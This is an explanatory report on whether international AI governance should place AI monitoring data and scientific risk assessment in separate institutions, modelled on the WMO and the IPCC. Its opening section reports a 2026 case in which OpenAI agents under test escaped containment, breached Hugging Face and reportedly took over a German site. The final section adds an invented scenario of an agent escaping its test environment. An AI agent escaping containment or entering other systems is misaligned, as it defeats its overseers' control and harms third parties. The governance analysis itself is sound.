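# Separating AI monitoring data collection from scientific risk assessment in different institutions

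## What would be separated, and what exists for AI today

Several proposals for the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) call for two separate institutions. The first would gather and publish records of how much computing power exists and where, how AI models score on tests, and what has gone wrong with AI systems. The second, a panel of experts, would judge what those records mean for the risks of AI. The proposals borrow this design from climate science, where the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) coordinates weather observation and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the research. Supporters hope the separation would protect the records from political pressure, though sceptics expect that pressure to shift to the panel.

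Separation would mean that one institution counts the incidents and test results, and another judges whether they add up to a danger. Both jobs were involved in a case in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for developers. (An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal on its own, using software tools.) Hugging Face reported the intrusion first. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

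The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It has at least five entries on this breach, dated 25 July to 6 September. The earliest, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), describes one agent attacking one company over three days. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes several cases and more than one victim, but reports that no agents left OpenAI's network. A September entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), reports that thousands of agents escaped and also took over a German programming site, where they posted more than 18,000 messages. An AI system writes these summaries, and the OECD warns above each one that the summary does not represent the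 official views of the organisation or its members. Someone measuring whether such incidents became more frequent in 2026 could count this breach as one incident, as five, or as one for each company hit, and each choice would produce a different trend.

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel), a group of scientists working under the United Nations, issued a press release about the breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that OpenAI's success in stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. Even a very good list of incidents could not support that finding without experts to weigh the breach against other research on how agents behave.

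The table fixes names for these jobs and for the institutions that do them.

| Term | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data | Regularly gathered records about AI systems and their use, such as computing capacity, test results, incident reports and usage figures | The OECD's entries on the Hugging Face breach |
| Risk assessment | An expert judgement of how likely and how serious a harm is, drawn from data and research | The UN AI Panel's finding about control of more capable agents |
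| Data body | An institution that gathers, checks, stores and publishes monitoring data and does not judge risk | None in pure form; the OECD monitor comes nearest |
| Assessment panel | A group of experts that judges what the evidence shows about risk and does not run the data collection | The UN AI Panel |
| Combined body | One institution that both gathers data and draws conclusions from them | A government institute that tests AI models and reports what the results mean |
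| Data supplier | The state, company or laboratory that holds the data and hands them over | OpenAI, for the records of its agents |
| Observing network | Many measuring points run by different owners to common standards, whose readings are shared | None so far |

Separating data collection from risk assessment means putting the data body and the assessment panel in different institutions, each with its own staff, budget and governing board. The OECD monitor is an imperfect example of a data body because it also labels each event an "incident" (roughly, harm done) or a "hazard" (roughly, harm that could have followed), which requires some judgement.

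### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

This division differs from an older one, between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, though people often confuse the two. The standard statement of the older division is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council that specialists call the Red Book. Congress wanted to know whether the agencies that regulate cancer-causing chemicals should hand their scientific assessments to a separate body. The report divides risk assessment into four steps: whether a substance can cause a harm (hazard identification), how the harm grows with the dose (dose-response assessment), how much of the substance people are exposed to (exposure assessment), and the overall risk to a population (risk characterization). It calls the choice among possible responses risk management, which also takes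 account of costs, law and public values.

The Red Book's diagram of the process runs from research and field measurement to risk assessment and then to risk management. The 1983 debate was about separating assessment from management. The AI proposals would separate measurement from assessment, and the reasons for the first separation do not automatically apply to the second. Critics in the early 1980s feared that a regulator set on a ban, or set against one, would distort the science to support its decision. With AI data, the fear is that whoever judges the danger will also choose what gets counted, or that others will suspect this. Even for assessment and management, the Red Book asked agencies to keep the two clearly distinct in concept but advised against housing them in separate organisations, partly because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other.

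The UN has already separated AI risk assessment from risk management, the distinction the 1983 Red Book describes. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN AI Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Governments discuss policy at a separate yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also has no power to regulate. Proposals for new bodies still combine these tasks. After the Panel's statement in September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Setting standards is risk management, while verification depends on measurement. An institution that did both would cross the Red Book's division as well as the one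 the AI proposals would make between data collection and risk assessment.

### The UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and don't represent governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names from more than 2,600 applications, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite a US objection to the selection process, the Inquirer reported. The United States and China each have two members, the maximum allowed. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, are the Canadian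 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The Assembly asked the Panel for one summary report a year and for shorter thematic briefs as the members see fit. The members are to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and they may consult outside experts informally. The resolution gives them no power to demand data from a state or a company, and no mandate to measure anything. Money and staff are also modest, as the secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions. On paper, the Panel is an assessment panel in the strict sense of the table, but the Assembly created no data body to go with it.

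The resolution also limits the Panel to the non-military domain. This excludes autonomous weapons and, as the Panel interprets it, the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. A government that treated its most capable models as military assets could perhaps argue that those models fall outside the Panel's remit.

The Panel released its first product, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The text represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Its central difficulty is what the members call an evidence dilemma: governments need evidence to act well, but by the time the evidence is in, it may be too late. They list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

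- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to growth of the whole economy
- the effects on employment
- how far AI helps non-state groups to develop biological or chemical weapons
- the burden on energy, water and minerals
- the full effects of the global supply chain for AI
- whether the existing instruments of AI governance work
- the long-run effects on individuals and societies

Better data would close some of these gaps but do little for others. The Panel finds that nobody yet measures and reports AI's environmental burden in a standard way across the life of a system, from mining to waste, and a data body could clearly help with that. Better data would do little to reconcile forecasts of economic growth, which diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and what new work it will create. Employment falls between these two cases. The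 Panel compares American figures, in which workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations lost roughly 15% in relative employment, with Danish figures that show an effect near zero. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may well be right, but another panel could interpret the same data differently.

The Panel published its first thematic brief, the source of the finding about the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September as an advance unedited version. The brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. Bengio made the same distinction to reporters that day, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. He said that scientists know some things about AI risk and extrapolate others,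 and that they still disagree about the extrapolations. A brief goes through less scientific scrutiny than an annual report, as Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The next annual report should reach the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

A second assessment panel works alongside this one. Governments started the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and editions came out in 2025 and 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that when Bengio was asked at a summit session in February 2026 what had changed between the two editions, he named the rise of agents that work for long periods with access to credentials and the internet.

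### Where the panels get their data

The UN AI Panel is only allowed to synthesise existing evidence, so its members depend on what others have measured and chosen to publish. The July report and its references give a fair picture of who publishes these measurements.

Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which the Panel cites. Firms therefore hold most of the raw material: test results from before a release, logs of what users do, and records of failures. They publish some of it. Anthropic, for instance, has a system called Clio that turns private conversations with its chatbot into anonymous figures on use. But firms have no common standard for publishing such figures, and the maker of a model that anyone can download may never learn how people use it. The firms being evaluated also design most of the safety tests and set their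 own thresholds for holding a model back. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", citing another assessment panel's work, the International AI Safety Report.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models; the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. They are the nearest thing to an official source of measurements, but they combine measurement with assessment, since each institute interprets its own results for its own government. They need developers' cooperation to examine non-public models closely. The Panel regards the institutions that could independently assess capability and risk as still embryonic.

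Non-profit organisations do much of the regular measuring. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, is known for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon is an indicator, a single figure computed from raw data by a stated method. The Panel relies on this kind of measurement when it writes that the length of certain software tasks within reach of leading systems has been doubling every four to seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps public databases on models, benchmark scores, spending and company revenue. The first chart in the July report uses Epoch's data, and so does the statement that the best score on a hard set of mathematics problems rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. For another test in the same chart, the Panel refers to a leaderboard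 maintained by Scale AI, an AI company.

The breach shows how dependent such groups can be. OpenAI engaged METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that METR said its review would be brief and would answer a set list of questions without tracing the root causes. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The UN AI Panel's brief gives the same two figures, so the Panel's best numbers on the most serious incident of the year match those from a short inquiry arranged by the company responsible. That does not make the figures wrong, but OpenAI decided whom to engage, and no public authority could have ordered the same inquiry on the Panel's behalf.

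The last source is incident databases. The OECD's is the best known, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keeps another. The OECD monitor's notes on its labels refer to "the article", meaning press coverage, so the monitor is likely to miss incidents that no journalist hears about. European law will eventually require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which should produce more reliable records, but only for systems on the European market.

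An observing network needs many measuring points under different owners, common standards, and an arrangement to share the readings. AI has the different owners, but METR, the institutes and the companies each measure with their own tasks, and the Panel finds no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions. Epoch AI comes closest to pooling the results, but it is a private organisation that does so by choice, and companies have no agreement with it to keep publishing their scores. AI already has two versions of the assessment half of the climate design. The full division would also require building the data half, from records that private firms mostly own.

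## How weather observation and climate assessment are divided

Countries exchanged weather readings for more than a century before they created the IPCC to assess climate risk, whereas in AI, risk assessment came first. *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40* (Zillman, 2019) traces international cooperation in meteorology back to the early nineteenth century. The International Meteorological Organization followed in 1873, the WMO succeeded it in 1950, and the IPCC was set up in 1988.

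Weather services first exchanged readings to help with forecasting. Weather crosses borders within hours, so a forecaster in Vienna needs this morning's readings from France and Italy, and forecasters there need Austrian readings on other days. A service that shared its readings therefore got useful ones back almost at once. The long climate record is largely a by-product of this network, which nobody designed to detect global warming or assess its dangers. Climate scientists therefore have to work with stations that weather services placed, moved or closed for their own reasons.

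The founders of the IPCC therefore added an assessment panel to a data system that already worked, rather than splitting a combined body. Governments wanted to keep that data system for reasons that had little to do with climate policy.

### From a thermometer to the exchange system

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sets common standards for instruments and reports, but it owns no weather stations. Its members, 193 states and territories, take the measurements. For example, when a station owned by Nepal's national weather service records a temperature, the Nepalese state is the data supplier. The service's staff check the reading and may correct it or withhold it.

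The service then publishes the reading through the WMO Information System 2.0 (WIS 2.0), the network weather services use to exchange data. According to the WMO, WIS 2.0 has been in regular operation since January 2025. An older network, the Global Telecommunication System, has carried such readings since 1971. In a draft guide to WIS 2.0, the WMO acknowledges that a 2007 attempt to improve on the older network had only limited success.

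Each participating weather service runs at least one node, a server that offers the service's data and sends a short message whenever new data arrives. Global brokers pass these messages on to users. Global caches keep copies of the data so that thousands of users do not all have to download it from one small server, and global discovery catalogues let people search for what is available. *WIS 2.0 Update* (Elliott, 2026), a presentation from the European weather satellite agency EUMETSAT, lists four brokers, six caches, three catalogues and two monitoring centres as of June 2026. The caches hold only the data that members have to share freely. Users get other data from the supplier's own node, where the supplier can control access.

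The brokers and caches pass the reading on unchanged. If Nepal discovers a mistake, it sends a corrected version. Outsiders can also object at this stage. Large forecasting centres routinely compare incoming readings with their models' predictions and flag stations whose readings look wrong, but correcting the reading remains Nepal's job.

The WMO's *WIS2 Operational Newsletter (No.3)* (2026) counts 116 nodes in operation on 30 June 2026. They represent 92 of the WMO's 193 members, or 48%. Nodes for Nepal, Russia and the Pacific islands of Niue and Tokelau went live in the first half of the year. The share of members with a node is 77% in North America, Central America and the Caribbean, 75% in South America, 60% in Africa, 41% in the South-West Pacific, 35% in Asia and 26% in Europe.

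That European figure mostly measures progress in replacing old technology rather than willingness to share. The old Global Telecommunication System still runs alongside its replacement, WIS2. Under the WMO's *Guidance on transition from GTS/WIS1 to WIS2*, national centres should complete the move preferably by 2030, and no later than 2033.

Before a node goes live, one of the WMO's 15 main information centres tests whether it meets the technical specification. The test does not check whether the node's temperature data are correct. Twelve of the centres, including those in Beijing, Moscow and Washington, have carried out such tests so far.

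### What countries have to share

A country could run a working node and publish little data on it, so the WMO also has rules on what data its members must share with each other. The rules grew out of a commercial dispute. By the early 1990s, some weather services, mainly in Europe, were selling data and forecasts and did not want private competitors to get the same data for free. Others feared that charges and restrictions would spread until the data exchange collapsed.

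In 1995 the World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of the WMO's members, adopted *Resolution 40* as a compromise. Under the resolution, members "shall" provide essential data freely and without restriction, and "should" provide additional data. Essential data were the data countries need to protect life and property and to describe and forecast the weather and climate accurately. Zillman calls the resolution a watershed, and in some respects the end of a golden age of cooperation.

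In October 2021, an extraordinary session of the Congress replaced Resolution 40 and separate resolutions on hydrological and climate data with a single Unified Data Policy (WMO, 2021). The policy covers weather, climate, hydrology, atmospheric composition, snow and ice, the oceans and space weather. It keeps the two tiers but renames them core and recommended data. Members must share core data freely and without restriction, and they should share recommended data. A supplier may attach conditions to recommended data, for example in a licence, but should still provide them free of charge to public researchers and educators for non-commercial work.

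The Nepalese reading's tier depends on the station. Readings from the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON) are core data. The Congress began designing this network in 2019 to serve global weather models and climate reanalysis, in which scientists run a modern forecasting model over old observations to reconstruct past weather. GBON requires members worldwide to operate a surface station at least every 200 kilometres on land, with hourly reports, and a weather-balloon station at least every 500 kilometres, with two soundings a day. If the Nepalese station belongs to GBON, Nepal must share the noon reading in real time or close to it. If the station belongs only to the regional network, it produces recommended data, and Nepal has more freedom.

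Climate records have their own rules. Core data include readings from two worldwide climate networks, one on the surface and one in the upper air. They also include the essential climate variables, a standard list of quantities that scientists need to track the climate, but only to the extent that the member holds them in a digital archive. Temperatures recorded only in handwritten ledgers are therefore outside the duty. The policy tentatively allows a delay of up to one year for core climate data, which would make a reading useless for forecasting but hardly matters for research on changes over decades.

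The strict tier also has exceptions. Measurements of greenhouse gases and other components of the atmosphere are core data in principle, but they become recommended data if the organisation that made them must follow a policy that requires licences.

The policy does not in principle create new obligations by itself, according to the WMO (2021). The specific duties are in the WMO's technical regulations, which the Congress can change. The resolution recognises the right of governments, once they have done their utmost to comply, to choose how and how far they make data available under their own laws. It provides for monitoring and public reporting of compliance, but not for penalties.

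A government that held back core data would therefore break a commitment without facing a fine. The resolution appeals to self-interest instead. It warns that international exchange cannot last without reciprocity and says that global forecasting models need a steady supply of observations from everywhere. A country that withholds data can make its own forecasts worse by weakening those models. The guidelines attached to the policy also argue that the benefits of open data far outweigh the income a weather service could earn by selling the data.

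### From many readings to one global figure

Research groups have to combine a temperature reading from Nepal with thousands of others to show that the planet has warmed, and several groups do this independently. The best-known global temperature records come from the US agencies NASA and NOAA, the British Met Office with the University of East Anglia, and Berkeley Earth, a non-profit in California.

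The groups' methods differ, but the basic arithmetic is similar. They usually start with each station's average temperature for a month and subtract its average for the same calendar month over a reference period of about 30 years. The difference is called an anomaly. If the Nepalese station averaged 21.4 °C this June and 20.6 °C in June over the reference period, its anomaly is +0.8 °C. Anomalies are easier to combine than temperatures because a mountain station and a valley station can differ by ten degrees and still warm by similar amounts.

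The groups then divide the globe into boxes and average the anomalies within each box, using sea-surface temperatures for the oceans. The global figure is the average over all boxes, weighted by area:

global anomaly = Σ(area of box × anomaly of box) ÷ Σ(area of box)

The weighting matters because boxes drawn along lines of latitude and longitude become smaller towards the poles. The resulting indicator already includes choices made by the groups rather than by anyone in Nepal, such as how to fill regions without stations and how to correct for a station that moved.

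Each group controls its own record and can revise it whenever it finds a better method. A revision in California does not change the original reading in Nepal or the British record. Anyone who distrusts a record can compute another from the underlying readings. The physicist Richard Muller started the Berkeley Earth project to do this, partly because he doubted the existing records, and he found much the same warming.

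The groups describe their methods and results in scientific journals. Referees can object before publication, and other scientists can publish objections afterwards. The IPCC works mainly from this published literature.

### How the IPCC turns papers into an assessment

The IPCC says that it "does not conduct any research nor does it monitor climate related data", and that its authors are scientists who volunteer to assess the thousands of papers that appear each year. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. The physical science group would see the Nepalese reading only as a tiny part of a global record.

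Governments are in charge of the IPCC. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) describes how the organisation works, to help people planning a similar panel on drug-resistant infections. The 195 member governments are the "panel" in the IPCC's name. They meet twice a year, and at the start of each assessment cycle they elect a bureau of about 40 experts to lead the work.

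In 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the IPCC to identify elements for a possible climate convention in addition to its assessment work. After the IPCC's first assessment report in 1990, a separate committee took over the policy response and negotiated the UN climate convention of 1992. Climate institutions therefore separated assessing a risk from managing it, the distinction made in the Red Book, only after the IPCC had begun.

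Governments influence an IPCC report before writing begins. After experts meet to draft an outline, member governments decide whether to have a report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The working group's bureau, which governments elect, selects the authors and may add experts it knows from their publications.

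The bureau must aim for author teams with a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, gender balance, and a mix of new and experienced authors. Each team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. The bureau must then tell the governments how far it met these aims.

**Writing and review.** The first draft goes to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. A revised draft then goes to governments and experts for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments. Authors must consider the comments, but they decide the wording of the chapters. Two to four review editors oversee each chapter, and they may not be authors or reviewers of the same material. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, says the editors' job is to ensure that substantive comments get proper consideration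 and that the text reflects genuine controversies.

Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies. Anyone can then see what a government asked for at this stage and how the authors responded.

Skea (2025), the IPCC's chair, told a conference in Athens that lead authors must record scientifically or technically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

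**Endorsement by governments.** The IPCC uses three words for endorsement, and each has an exact meaning.

| Text | What governments do | How closely they go through it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for Policymakers | Approve it | Line by line |
| Longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the working groups | Adopt it | Section by section, about a page or less at a time |
| Full report with all its chapters | Accept it as comprehensive, objective and balanced | Without line-by-line discussion |
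| Technical papers that draw on earlier reports | Comment in writing, after which authors finalise the text with the bureau | No formal endorsement |

The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on it in writing, then meet to approve it line by line. Their approval means the summary is consistent with the facts in the full report. The whole panel must then accept the summary but can't change it, because every government could take part in the working group's session.

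The full report gets much lighter treatment, partly because it is too long for delegates to negotiate. Its cover has to state that governments have accepted it "but not approved in detail", and its authors remain responsible for the content of the chapters. Although the summary is supposed to follow the chapters, authors may still change a chapter after acceptance where this is necessary to make it consistent with the approved summary. They must list such changes in writing.

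Scientists attend these sessions, and under the procedures the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, "should be consulted" on whether the summary fits the report. They have no formal veto, but their view carries weight because approval is meant to certify that the summary is consistent with the underlying chapters.

Under its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) must use its best endeavours to reach consensus, and delegates do not settle scientific statements by majority vote. If consensus fails, governments explain their differing views and can have them recorded. Differences on scientific matters belong in the scientific document itself. For procedural disputes, the IPCC applies the WMO's General Regulations, which provide for votes. In practice, a few determined governments can hold up a sentence until delegates find wording that nobody blocks. Hughes and colleagues note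 that such negotiations have led to some passages being reworded and others removed.

The summary on physical science that governments approved in August 2021 gives the global surface temperature in 2011–2020 as 1.09 °C above the 1850–1900 level, with a range of 0.95 to 1.20 °C. Readings from Nepal contributed a little to that figure. A delegate could ask for a clearer sentence, a different comparison period or a caveat, and could refuse to move on until the others agreed. But delegates could not change the readings, the research groups' records or the papers on which the chapter relied.

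Since 2011 the IPCC has had a protocol under which anyone may submit a suspected error in a published report for investigation.

The whole assessment procedure takes years, whereas the noon reading can reach forecasters around the world within minutes. The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and the IPCC expects to release the concluding Synthesis Report by late 2029. It announced this schedule in a January 2026 statement on the planned withdrawal of the United States, where it also said that participation remains open to every UN and WMO member.

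### Where the two institutions overlap

The WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC in 1988, and the WMO's *Programmes world map* still lists the panel among the programmes the WMO co-sponsors. The IPCC's secretariat, with a staff of 15, is in the WMO's headquarters in Geneva, and the email address for reporting errors in IPCC reports is a WMO address. According to the IPCC's overview of its procedures, the WMO and UNEP both contribute regularly to its budget, and each pays for one senior member of the secretariat. The IPCC's trust fund operates under the WMO's financial regulations.

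These ties are mostly administrative. The secretariat has no direct role in producing the assessments, and volunteer countries host the small technical units that support the authors. WMO officials do not pick the authors or edit the chapters. Still, a state that stopped paying its WMO dues would hurt both WMO's data collection and one source of the IPCC's income.

Nearly the same governments control both the WMO and the IPCC. They negotiated the WMO's data policy, just as they negotiate IPCC summaries. The approved version still has country names in brackets beside certain phrases, apparently to mark whose amendments they were. "Japan" appears next to "free and unrestricted", and "Peru" next to "effectively". Hughes and colleagues observe that the choice of a panel's parent body also affects who represents a country on it, because it suggests which government department should handle the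 work. With the WMO as a parent of the IPCC, the national weather service is an obvious candidate, so the agency that supplies a country's data may also represent it in the IPCC.

The WMO, too, goes beyond data. Its annual *State of the Global Climate* report brings together global temperature, sea level, ice and extreme weather. The 2024 edition combined six temperature records and put that year at about 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 level. It also explained that a single year above 1.5 °C does not mean the world has missed the long-term goal of the Paris Agreement. This is a politically important interpretation from the organisation that coordinates the observing network, and it was published within a few months without line-by-line approval by governments. By the strict definition, the WMO is therefore partly a combined body.

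The IPCC also helps set standards for measurement, work that would fall to the data body under a strict division. Besides its three working groups, it has a task force that develops the methods governments use to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions. Two more methodology reports are due in the current cycle, one on short-lived pollutants that affect the climate and one on removing and storing carbon dioxide. The IPCC is also revising its guidelines on climate impacts, and the new version will include indicators and metrics for adaptation.

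Research groups sit between the two institutions, and most of them are not fully independent of governments. NASA and NOAA are US government agencies. The Met Office is Britain's national weather service, so it supplies readings. It also operates nodes on WIS 2.0, runs one of the WMO's main information centres in Exeter, computes a global temperature record with the University of East Anglia, and employs scientists who have written for the IPCC. One organisation can therefore be involved in nearly every step from measuring temperatures to summarising the science. The main protection for the global figure at this stage is that several groups in different countries calculate it from largely the same readings. If a government pressured one group into showing less warming, anyone could see that its record differed from the others.

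## What the same division would look like for AI

Most proposals for AI would create a panel like the IPCC but nothing like the WMO. Some would create both but put them in one institution. Only two come close to the full division, and neither describes it in detail.

### Who would collect and who would assess

In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, 2025), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at the United Nations University, sorts the UN's methods of monitoring risk by who collects the data and who analyses them.

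| Arrangement | Who collects | Who analyses | Her examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment by the UN | UN | UN | The IPCC, the World Bank |
| National assessment by the UN | UN | UN | The international scale of food insecurity, which warns of famine |
| National self-assessment, reported to the UN | National bodies | National bodies first, then the UN | The World Health Organization's monitoring of epidemics |
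| National assessment with UN data | UN | National bodies | The World Bank's climate data portal |

The table wrongly places the IPCC in the top row, which describes a single body that both collects data and assesses risk. The IPCC collects no climate data. A government that relied on this table and asked for "an IPCC for AI" would get one institution doing both jobs, whereas climate science divides them between separate institutions.

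Fournier-Tombs's advice for AI is closer to the climate model than her table is. The UN AI Panel would start with global risks, while a separate observatory would use a defined set of metrics to track AI risk in as many countries as possible. She suggests that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory could do this, or a similar one at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The observatory would pass its results to the Panel and publish its data for anyone to analyse. She therefore proposes a data body, but one that would also analyse each country's risk. A government with a bad rating would have as much reason to attack the observatory as to attack the Panel.

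The other proposal that comes close is in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts about risk models. These models estimate how an AI system could lead to harm, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC that would compare risk models from independent groups and give an overall view. They also wanted a neutral third party, outside government and industry, to receive information that companies hesitate to give to a regulator. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator. The neutral party would collect information and the IPCC-like body would assess risk, but participants raised these as separate ideas, and the paper does not explain how the two institutions would work together.

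The best-known proposal from before the UN AI Panel existed comes from Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), whose paper *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* drew on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. They recommend two assessment tracks because they think no single process can be fast, rigorous and acceptable to most governments. On one, the UN would work with member states on broad reports over several years, much as the IPCC does. On the other, independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI only. Both tracks would synthesise existing research, so the proposal divides the work of assessment but doesn't change who collects the data.

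Pouget and colleagues observe that nobody systematically collects or publishes information on what AI systems can do and what effects they have. They suggest "trusted intermediaries" that would take data from companies, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. These intermediaries could become a data body, but Pouget and colleagues don't develop the idea.

Only part of their plan has happened. The UN AI Panel consists of experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year, which is closer to the scientist-led process they advised the UN against. Their second track continues in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers emerging risks from the most capable systems and is meant to complement the panel.

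Two proposals from 2025 also call only for panels. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, run a process similar to the IPCC's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposes working groups that would report twice a year and whenever something urgent comes up.

Other proposals separate monitoring from assessment but combine monitoring with rule-making. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus, with a "clear buffer" between its experts and policymakers. A different organisation would do the monitoring, set safety standards and possibly check whether states comply with them. Companies might then treat every request for data as an inspection. *International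 Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) goes further, proposing a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of AI models and could also order a pause in development.

The most ambitious plan for collecting data is for a combined body. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, give their observatory six tasks:

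- a standard database of incidents
- a registry of the most important AI systems
- shared data on spending, uses and applications
- working groups that gather data on the effects of AI, interpret them and make forecasts
- policy options and model laws for governments
- an annual report with predictions for the next two or three years

The first three are work for a data body, and the fourth mixes collection with assessment. The annual report is mostly assessment, and drafting model laws is risk management. Mulgan and colleagues nevertheless cite the IPCC as their model. A day earlier, the Carnegie Council (2023) had described the same observatory more narrowly, as a body for standardised reporting. The Carnegie Council's follow-up, *Soft Law in International AI Governance*, expects existing institutions to divide many of the tasks among themselves, so collection and assessment could still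 end up in different institutions.

An institution called an "observatory" might do more than collect data. The Geneva Observer's *What Global AI Governance Must Do* proposes an observatory that would itself assess AI's effects on society, such as job losses.

A few plans cover data collection without a panel. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends requiring AI companies and other relevant actors to report incidents to an independent outside body, such as a government agency or a professional association. The OECD plans to accept incident reports from the public and from organisations, which would make its monitor less dependent on the press. The OECD also released a common reporting framework in early 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). But the institutions do not exist yet. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness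 Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed sessions in which participants were still trying to clarify what institutions and infrastructure serious incidents would require.

### A charter for each body

None of these papers includes rules for both the data body and the panel. A full design would need a charter for each.

**The data body** would gather records of computing capacity, test results, incidents and usage, mostly from companies, though outsiders can see some of this too. The targets for public monitoring in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) include large computing clusters, the amount of training under way at leading companies, and unusual market activity that might point to AI systems acting on their own. A data body could record the clusters fairly easily, but market activity suits it less well because someone has to decide what counts as unusual. The same problem arises with the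 paper's idea of having language models score large volumes of public material for signs that people are losing control of AI. A data body that did this would at least have to publish the scoring instructions.

The data body could also compute totals, shares, rates and averages by a published method. For example, the UN AI Panel found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters in 2025, and China 15%, as The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* reports. The calculation is simple:

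US share = computing power of US clusters ÷ computing power of all 500 clusters

A data body could publish that figure, but it would have to warn users that the figure leaves out clusters nobody knows about. It could not say that such concentration is dangerous, call any level of risk safe or acceptable, explain why a trend is rising, forecast where it will go, or recommend a policy.

The assessment panel could do most of what the data body may not, including assessing risks, explaining causes, making forecasts and saying how confident it is. It could also conclude that the data are too poor to support any finding, and criticise the data body's methods in public. It could not change a record, delay a release or run its own regular data collection. Like the UN AI Panel today, it would not prescribe policy.

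The panel could request new measurements but not order them. The data body would have to reply publicly within a fixed time, say 60 days, and give reasons if it refused. A panel that could order measurements might focus the whole programme on a danger it already believed in. It would then be both choosing what to measure and judging the risk, which the division is meant to prevent. Without any right to request measurements, though, the panel would have to work with whatever the data body found convenient to measure.

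The table applies both charters to some possible statements.

| Statement | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Companies reported six incidents from April to June, up from three in the previous quarter | Data body |
| Four companies reported for the first time this quarter | Data body |
| Most of the increase comes from better reporting | Assessment panel |
| Agents will probably become harder to contain over the next year | Assessment panel |
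| Companies should stop testing such agents | Neither; this is for governments to decide |

### One incident, from the company to the risk finding

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent in early May. The agent finds a way out of the test environment and spends 31 hours in the computers of two other firms before one of them notices. (The case and all its figures are invented.)

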